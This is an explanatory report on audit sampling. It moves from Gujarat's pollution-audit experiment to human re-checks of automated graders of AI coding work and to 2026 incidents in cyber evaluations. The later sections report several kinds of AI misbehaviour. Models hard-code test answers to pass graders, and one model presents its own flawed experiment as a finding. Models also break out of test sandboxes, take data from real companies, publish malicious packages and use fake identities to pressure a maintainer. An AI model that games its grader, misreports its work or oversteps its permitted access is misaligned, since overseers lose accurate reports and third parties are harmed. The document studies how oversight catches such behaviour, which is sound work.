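Under the old system, auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points. The break-even formula, σ²/b², gives 0.56 × 0.44/0.29², or about three. Three honest measurements at randomly chosen plants would therefore have estimated the overall compliance rate as accurately, on average, as the thousands of readings in the auditors' reports.

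Like the central monitors of a clinical trial, the regulator could have noticed the cluster of readings just below the limit without visiting any sites. But the cluster alone would not have proved that auditors were inventing numbers. Plants might have been saving money by cutting emissions only enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants already met. The re-checks ruled out both explanations, because the plants' true emissions did not cluster just below the limit. True emissions were also far below the limit more often than the auditors reported, since an auditor who isn't going to take a sample has no reason to work out which plants are unusually clean.

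Advance notice of audits can explain only a small part of the 29-point gap, unless the new system somehow discouraged plants from running their filters harder on audit days. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the re-checks would happen, so some of the gap could have arisen without any dishonesty by the auditors. But plants under the new system also knew their audit dates, and there the gap was only about 5 points.

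The improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one.

### Pollution fell while reported pollution rose

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit report. This mattered because around 30% of plants failed to file in any given year, and the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to file.

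Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, the four economists' research centre, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the estimated difference also came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

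The share of readings within the legal limits was about 3 percentage points higher under the new system, a difference that could easily be chance. The plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant up to 1.5 times over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over, it did so in more than 70%.

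Over the two years, however, auditors reported pollution readings about 0.10 standard deviations higher for plants under the new system than for the others. A regulator who had only those reports might have concluded that the reform was making the plants dirtier.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, according to a tentative estimate by Duflo and colleagues that leaves out some of the plants' costs.

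### How a few re-checks can make honesty pay

The earlier examples used small samples to estimate how wrong a larger set of figures was. A random re-check can also change the figures themselves, because the person producing them doesn't know which ones somebody will measure again.

Suppose that an auditor saves 20,000 rupees by inventing the readings for one plant. This is roughly what Duflo and colleagues thought the sampling and laboratory work cost. Let q be the chance of a re-check, and L the amount the auditor loses if a re-check exposes the invention. An auditor who cares only about money will take the measurements if the expected loss is larger than the saving:

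q × L > 20,000, that is, when L > 20,000/q.

With a 20% chance of a re-check, the penalty for an invented report has to exceed 100,000 rupees to deter it. Withholding the 45,000-rupee fee for that report would not be enough. A ban from auditing could be, because it could easily cost a busy team more than 100,000 rupees.

The calculation is different for a team that invents everything. If it audits 15 plants, the legal maximum, it would save 300,000 rupees. It would almost certainly be re-checked at least once, but the regulator can impose only one ban, however many re-checks the team fails.

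| Chance of a re-check at each plant | Penalty needed to deter one false report | Chance that 15 false reports meet a re-check | Single penalty needed to deter all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100,000 rupees | 96% | 311,000 rupees |
| 5% | 400,000 rupees | 54% | 559,000 rupees |
| 1% | 2,000,000 rupees | 14% | 2,144,000 rupees |

(The table assumes that a re-check always exposes an invented reading.)

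A regulator who cuts re-checks from one plant in five to one in twenty needs a penalty four times as large to deter an occasional false report, but less than twice as large to deter large-scale fabrication. A few re-checks therefore deter habitual cheats better than they deter somebody who falsifies one important figure.

Under Gujarat's second-year pay scheme, a few re-checks also determined an auditor's fee at every plant it audited. A team with 15 plants would lose 262,500 rupees (15 × 17,500) if it dropped from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter. It could save slightly more, 300,000 rupees, by inventing all its readings, so the bonus alone might not have been enough to deter this. But auditors could also expect to lose future work, or their certificates, if the re-checks showed them to be unreliable.

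A regulator could save money by re-checking very rarely and setting enormous penalties, but a small firm may be unable to pay 2 million rupees. Pollution also varies from day to day, so an honest reading can differ from a re-check ten days later, and a regulator who ruined auditors over one discrepancy would ruin some honest ones. Averaging many readings before penalising anyone reduces that danger. If re-checks expose only half of the false reports they cover, the penalty for each exposed report has to double to deter auditors as much.

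Deterrence and estimation also require different sample sizes. Four hundred random re-checks estimate the rate of false reports about equally well whether there are 2,000 reports or 2 million. But each report's chance of being re-checked falls from 20% to 0.02%. At 0.02%, the threat of a re-check is negligible unless one bad result has consequences for everything the report's author produced.

Some direct evidence, which Duflo and colleagues call tentative, suggests that auditors responded to the threat of re-checks. Auditors working under the old system had no reason to expect re-checks until the colleges arrived near the end of the second year. After an audit firm had been re-checked, its reports on other plants under the old system became more accurate.

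### Which of the four changes mattered

The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, so the experiment tested them together and cannot show how much each contributed. Some would probably have achieved little alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the re-checks. A randomly assigned auditor could not have done the work if the fee didn't cover its cost.

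The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution under the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second. The timing fits the new bonus, though something else could have changed at the same moment. The bonus can't account for the whole improvement, because auditors under the new system already reported higher readings than their counterparts in the first year.

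Research elsewhere also suggests that payment and checking work together. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

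The case for rotation is less clear. Gujarat's old rules already made plants change audit firms after three years, and the auditors still misreported. Compulsory rotation does little if the client chooses the auditor, because a plant that has to replace one lenient auditor can hire another. Frequent changes also waste knowledge in fields where auditors take a long time to understand a client. For financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better.

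These findings have influenced proposals for AI. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites the Gujarat trial to argue that AI companies should ideally not select or directly pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often cap one client's share of an audit firm's fees at 10 or 15%.

### When nobody can take a second measurement

The re-checks worked because two competent people with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. Auditors of carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their emissions, have a harder task. For a forest project, they have to judge how many trees people would have cut down if the project had not existed. Another auditor can review the reasoning but can't measure what would have happened.

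Project developers also choose and pay these auditors. According to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds* (2025), Cynthia Giles, who studied the market with Cary Coglianese at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that this may lead auditors to unconsciously interpret evidence in their clients' favour. Giles and Coglianese write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that most projects that have been closely examined have greatly exaggerated their climate benefits.

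The evidence about carbon-offset auditors is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) explains that the researchers looked at 95 projects that earlier research had identified as significantly overstating their benefits. Verra, the registry that certified the projects, objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that it had 2,485 registered projects and that the researchers picked ones they knew to be bad. Verra has a business to defend, but it is right that such a selection can't show how often auditors fail, only that they approved many bad projects. The selection also doesn't separate the effect of payment from the difficulty of the judgement. The Gujarat researchers could do this because they changed the auditors' terms while the measurements stayed the same.

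### From the experiment to national rules

The Gujarat regulator helped to design the experiment and had real powers over the plants. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once because of a violation. Accurate audits might have changed little if the plants had expected the regulator to ignore the findings. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the staff doing re-checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors, in which case their work would need checking too.

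Gujarat adopted part of the system statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's account doesn't mention random re-checks or pay for accuracy. If the state left them out, the experiment provides little evidence about how well the remaining changes work.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change issued national rules that also require random assignment of auditors. Under these rules, the government can permanently ban an auditor for falsifying or concealing data. But the rules leave the size of the audit fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's jobs, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for pooled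 payment and rotation, and notes that nearly one in five posts at the national pollution regulator was vacant in May 2025.

In March 2026, the government put the National Productivity Council, a public body, in charge of certifying and monitoring the auditors. By June, the council had not opened applications for auditors.

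## Automated grading of AI work: what human reviewers found in samples

In Gujarat, staff from engineering colleges could repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. AI developers can't recheck that large a share of their models' work, because a model can attempt thousands of tasks in a day. They leave most of the scoring to automated graders, some of which are AI models. Since 2025, several groups have asked people to re-examine some of the scored work, mostly computer code. The reviewers found that graders passed a lot of code that the projects concerned would not have accepted, and failed some correct code.

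### Tests and AI judges

The simplest automated grader is a set of software tests. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI coding, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The model gets a description of a bug and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the bug. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything else. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

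Tests can't measure how well a report is argued or how easy code is to read. For such work, developers use an AI judge, a language model that scores the output against written criteria. AI judges are cheap and flexible, but they can miss the same problems as the model they are grading. A model's own account of its work can also sway them, as it swayed automated monitors in the 2026 cyber evaluations of Claude.

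In an evaluation, the average score is the result, but in training the scores also change the model. The model attempts each task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

### How a model learns its grader's mistakes

Suppose a model solves a hard programming task properly in 1 attempt out of 100. In another 5, it hard-codes the answers the tests expect. The grader passes all six, so it reports 6% success when the true figure is 1%, an error of 5 percentage points. Training then reinforces the six passing attempts, five of which are cheats. If training continued until every attempt passed, with the same mix of methods, the grader would report 100% success when the true figure was 17%.

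Random grading mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. If a grader passes one wrong answer in twenty by chance, no kind of wrong answer passes more often than another, so the model can't learn which kind to produce. Errors do more harm when they depend on something the model can control, such as an answer's length, its tone or a hard-coded result. User ratings had this flaw when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on them, because users reliably rewarded flattery.

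A model in training adapts to its grader, unlike the 2021 survey respondents, who did not change their behaviour to exploit Facebook's sampling. The grader's bias can therefore grow from one week to the next, so a human re-check done before a round of training is poor evidence about the same grader afterwards.

### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR examined whether software projects could use AI-written code that passes tests. An AI agent attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR picked one attempt per task at random, and its staff judged whether the project could merge the code, meaning add it to the main version, without substantial extra work. They looked for faulty logic, missing tests or documentation, bad formatting and other weaknesses. The agent's code "often passed all test cases but very rarely passed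 manual review", according to a later progress report by METR (2025).

With 18 tasks, any percentage has a margin of error of up to 23 points either way. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, and they weren't maintainers, the people who run a project and decide which changes to merge.

METR (2026) fixed several of these weaknesses in a larger study, published that March. It paid four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 had written them. The counts by model add up to 265 patches that had passed the tests, and the other 31 match the number of failing patches that METR had reviewed in a pilot and a side check. METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

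METR's figures imply that just under 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, a gap of 35 points. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which had passed the tests and already been merged into the project. METR treated 68% as the highest score anyone could expect and divided the maintainers' figures by it, which raises the models' merge rate to just over 33% and narrows the gap to 24 points.

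The adjustment assumes that maintainers turned down good AI patches as often as they turned down the human originals. Some evidence suggests those rejections were matters of taste, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. They were also reviewing fixes for old bugs without the projects' usual automatic checks. The acceptance rate for human fixes is based on 47 fixes, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points that METR's published margins leave out. If the true rate were 55%, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30, so the tests were too generous in either case. With a 24-point bias, the break-even formula, σ²/b², gives about four patches, so reviewing that many chosen at random would estimate the merge rate as accurately as the tests do.

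The adjusted gap also varied between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so nobody can tell whether pytest is a stricter project or METR happened to recruit a strict reviewer.

Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. For those, the test results were accurate on the narrower question of whether the code worked. The tests are therefore more useful to an overseer who wants to know whether a model can find and fix a bug than to one who wants to know how much work the model would save a maintainer. METR also points out that human developers normally revise their work after getting comments, while the models had a single attempt. It doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

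Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of grader. METR often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length.

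The sample established a gap between the maintainers' figures and the test scores but was too small to show whether the gap was growing. The maintainers' figures rose more slowly, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### When the tests reject correct code

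METR assumed that human reviewers would also have rejected any patch that failed the tests. This assumption has some support, since maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. But METR had not chosen those patches at random, and even in a random sample, one such task in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

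OpenAI looked for this kind of error in an audit it published in February 2026. It selected the 138 of the 500 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person.

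In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task required a program to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The tests loaded a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a human patch that had fixed three.

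The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. This selection also determined what OpenAI's engineers could find. Overly strict tests turn up among the failures because they make models fail, while METR found overly lax tests, which let bad code through, by reviewing the passes.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers, since the tasks and their solutions are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a detail that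 the tests required and that was introduced in a later version of the software.

Strict tests therefore lowered scores on the benchmark, while lax tests and memorised answers raised them. A model that solved every task except the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best published score had reached 80.9%. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but it also published evidence that its own model had memorised answers. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, a review page by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

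OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34% of the public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 to be broken, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so all three figures leave out any flaws it missed.

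The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a third of the tasks were broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed many of the broken ones. Some of these had tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass. For others, a model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

### Building maintainers' standards into the grader

Human review of every patch would be slow, so Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' judgement into an automated grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, they listed what a patch had to do before they would merge it.

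To check those requirements, the grader runs ordinary tests on the model's code. It also runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. Other checks limit how many files and lines the patch may change. An AI judge assesses style and design, and another AI tool adapts the tests when a valid solution uses different names. A patch that misses any requirement marked as a "blocker" scores zero.

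To test their own graders, the maintainers each wrote a deliberately bad solution, which should fail, and an unusual but valid one, which should pass. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode passes wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition made that comparison itself, and *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI's review of the next version, gives the verdict "Not enough info". The benchmark is a more careful automated grader rather than a human audit, because only AI judges and tests check a new model's patches.

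Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced larger tasks from 55% more projects and 43% more blockers. It put more weight on thoroughness, for example whether a model that fixes a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. Scores fell for all eight models that Cognition compared:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
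| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had advertised the model's 50.0% score as within one point of Claude Fable 5.1. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version of the benchmark and 6.2 on the new one. Since the gain from Cognition's training was about the same on both versions, the drop seems to reflect harder tasks, on which both models did much worse, rather than tuning to the old benchmark. Cognition deserves some credit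 for publishing a result that made its own product look worse.

The scores are still hard to interpret as absolute levels. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, often because Cognition's reviewers had found problems in that patch. Much accepted human code might also fail by that standard, just as METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human fixes.

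### Eleven tasks marked by hand

Epoch AI moved further from automated grading by testing models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, when six models each attempted 11 tasks once. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account.

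Epoch graded the models' work by the criteria it would apply to an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models could take over 65% of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

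In November Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

The index and the hand-marked tasks measure different things, so both results could be right. But the 17-point gap is also uncertain because it comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to another, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 17 points either way. Giving each model a single attempt per task adds to the uncertainty, since the same model might do better or worse on a second try.

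The judges and tasks also come from one organisation. Epoch's staff know what they want from a chart, but another employer might want something different. Hong and colleagues disclose that Epoch removed a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Dropping solved tasks makes sense in a test of what models still can't do, but it means the average understates how much of Epoch's work the models could handle.

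The models ranked differently on other tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found it bad at software engineering. An overseer choosing between the two models would do better to compare them on the tasks closest to the intended use than to average the rankings.

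### Publishing the best of many attempts

A company can also inflate a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, which requires no change to the grader. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. Some companies could test several versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

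Suppose a company tests several versions, all with a true rating of 1300, and each measured rating has a typical error of 10 points. Some versions will score above 1300 by luck and others below. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about 8 points too high with three versions, 15 with ten and 20 with 27. This bias comes entirely from the choice of which rating to publish, and it occurs even if every vote is honest and each rating is unbiased when the site calculates it.

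A 20-point lead is small, because voters would prefer the higher-rated model only about 53% of the time. It can still move a model several places in the ranking when many models have similar ratings.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rightly objected that a version may come top because it really is better. If the true ratings of the 27 versions also varied by about 10 points, the best measured score would average 28 points above the middle, half of it real and half luck. Testing many versions is a reasonable way to find a good one. The company can then test the winner again with new votes and publish the second score, since the luck that helped it the first time won't carry over. But new votes from the same kind of visitor won't correct for a version that wins by pleasing voters instead of by being more useful.

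The study came mostly from researchers at Cohere, which competes with Meta, but an overseer could check the arithmetic of the selection effect without trusting them. FrontierCode has a milder selection effect, because Cognition shows each model at whichever level of reasoning effort gave it the highest score, which slightly favours models that offer more levels.

### Combining a grader with human re-checks

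Averaging a metric with an independent audit requires the overseer to guess how biased the metric might be. If people re-check some of the same items that the grader has scored, the overseer can measure the bias directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and the sample audits of cancer scans rest on a similar idea. In its basic form,

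estimate = grader's average on all items + average of (human score − grader's score) on the re-checked items.

Suppose a grader passes 70% of 10,000 outputs. People re-check 200 chosen at random and accept 100 of them. The grader passed 140 of those 200, including all 100 that people accepted, so the 40 disagreements are all false passes. The grader's pass rate in the sample is therefore too high by 40/200, or 20 percentage points. Subtracting this from 70% gives an estimate that people would accept 50% of all 10,000 outputs.

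The human scores alone also give 50%, but less precisely. If the sample had by chance contained too many good outputs, people might have accepted 54% of them and the grader might have passed 74%. The human scores alone would then give 54%. The combined method would still give 50%, because the gap between the two rates would be unchanged and the grader's scores on all 10,000 outputs would show how unusual the sample was.

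The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) depends on how much the difference between the two scores varies across outputs. The difference is −1 for 20% of outputs and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With 200 re-checks, the standard error is √(0.16/200), or 2.8 percentage points. The grader's average adds no sampling error because the grader has scored every output. For the human scores alone, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the standard error is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points.

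A bad grader can make the estimate less precise. If the grader had passed 70% of outputs at random, the variance of the difference would be 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46, and the standard error would rise to 4.8 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) dealt with this in *PPI++* by adding a weight, λ, that depends on how useful the grader is:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (grader's average on all items − grader's average on the sample).

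Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader's scores. The best value of λ is the covariance of the human and grader scores divided by the variance of the grader's scores. In the example, that is 0.15/0.21, or about 0.71.

| Method, with 200 human reviews | Standard error | Human reviews needed for the same precision without the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human scores alone | 3.5 points | 200 |
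| Basic combination (λ = 1) | 2.8 points | about 310 |
| Weighted combination (λ = 0.71) | 2.7 points | 350 |

The method requires choosing the re-checked items at random, or at least with known probabilities. OpenAI's 138 hard tasks are not such a sample, and applying their 59% rate to all 500 tasks would predict almost 300 flawed ones, which is probably too many. The method also assumes the human scores are correct. With METR's four maintainers, it would estimate what those four people would merge, and the estimate would reflect their tendency to reject a third of the code that projects had already accepted.

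### How many human reviews an AI judge can save

In the weighted version, the saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the human ones. With a very large number of judged outputs, using the judge reduces the number of human reviews needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ². In the example ρ² is 0.43, so 200 reviews with the judge give the same precision as 350 without it.

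*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method of correcting its scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This seriously limits the evaluation of new models, which may well be better than any available judge.

The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. A judge that marks a model's answers by comparing them with its own gives the right mark exactly when its own answer is right. Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge does no better. The judge then gives at most 900 right marks, and marking every answer correct would also give 900. Compared with marking every answer correct, the judge gains one right mark for each wrong answer it catches and loses one for each correct answer it fails. It must therefore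 fail at least as many correct answers as it catches wrong ones.

At best, then, the judge catches all 100 failures and wrongly fails another 100 answers. This makes ρ² 0.44, so the judge reduces the number of human reviews needed by 44%. The saving approaches 50% as the model's failures become rarer, but never exceeds it.

Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than this in their experiments. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) had reported that adding GPT-4's judgements made a set of human labels as informative as one up to 50% larger, which would save up to a third of the labels. Even a judge that is better than the model must be right about 97% of the time to save 90% of the human reviews, if half of the outputs are acceptable and the judge wrongly accepts outputs as often as it wrongly rejects them.

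The limit doesn't apply if the judge has information that makes it more accurate than the model, such as a correct answer to compare with. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges agreed with experts less often on questions the judges couldn't answer themselves, and that giving them a correct answer written by a person helped. A weaker judge with good reference answers agreed with people more often than a stronger judge with answers written by an AI. Someone still has to write those references, and for FrontierCode, a maintainer spent more than 40 hours on each task and its grading criteria.

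## Claude's cyber evaluations in 2026: 141,006 runs scanned inside, 43 run outside

To re-check a sample of a model's work, reviewers need a complete list of that work. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records for runs in which Claude had entered real computer systems without permission, but its list of runs turned out to be incomplete. That same month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one of Anthropic's models 43 times on a hacking exercise. In nine of those runs, it acted against real people or organisations.

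Both organisations used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers use these exercises to learn how much a model could help an attacker, so they usually switch off the filters that block cyberattacks in the model's public version.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs.

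All six runs used exercises from Irregular, an outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company when it came across a real one with almost the same name and took data from it. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. After its practice target shut down, an internal research model entered an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised the company as real.

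Even an outside auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either, so searching the company's own records was probably the only practical way to find the incidents.

### The fourth incident and the wider scan

The July review covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did in each run) and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on AI agents to search them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, says this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material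 for METR to review, and found a fourth incident among them.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own practice target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. The model then got into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic found this case itself, before METR had examined the transcripts. But METR's upcoming review gave the company a reason to recheck its records, much as the prospect of central review may have made cancer doctors read scans more carefully. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have found the missing transcripts if METR's review had not been planned.

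The July review had a faulty sampling frame, which is the list of cases that a scan or sample draws from. Anthropic could not have found the fourth incident, from January, however carefully it read the 141,006 runs, because the incident was not among them. Because of this gap, Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April. The fourth incident showed that Claude had been reaching real systems from Irregular's exercises about six months before anybody noticed.

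To fill gaps in its earlier search, Anthropic collected about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first-stage scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. Anthropic reports that this found the same four incidents and no others that were similarly severe or worse.

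The wider scan avoided July's mistake of relying on beliefs about which runs had internet access. Its first stage still set aside about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed. Setting them aside is reasonable in a search for break-ins over the internet, but it leaves out misbehaviour that needs no connection, such as sabotaging the company's own code. The rule for clean results applies only to failures that both stages would have recognised.

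Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the scan. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

The incident rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, even though the number of known incidents rose, because nearly all the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

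### Contractor conversations without a filter

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described a failure to screen contractors' conversations with Claude for dangerous biological content. Unlike in the cyber evaluations, where the evidence existed but the search missed it, the screening programs had logged nothing on the contractor platforms, so a wider search of the alert records would not have helped. Anthropic would have had to run the programs on the old exchanges, if it still had them. If one in a million of the 133 million exchanges had contained dangerous material, about 133 would have passed without an alert being logged.

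### Nine of 43 runs at AISI

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems. They traced it to an AI agent and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* says the evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models on two practice networks. In ten of the runs, investigators identified 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

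In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

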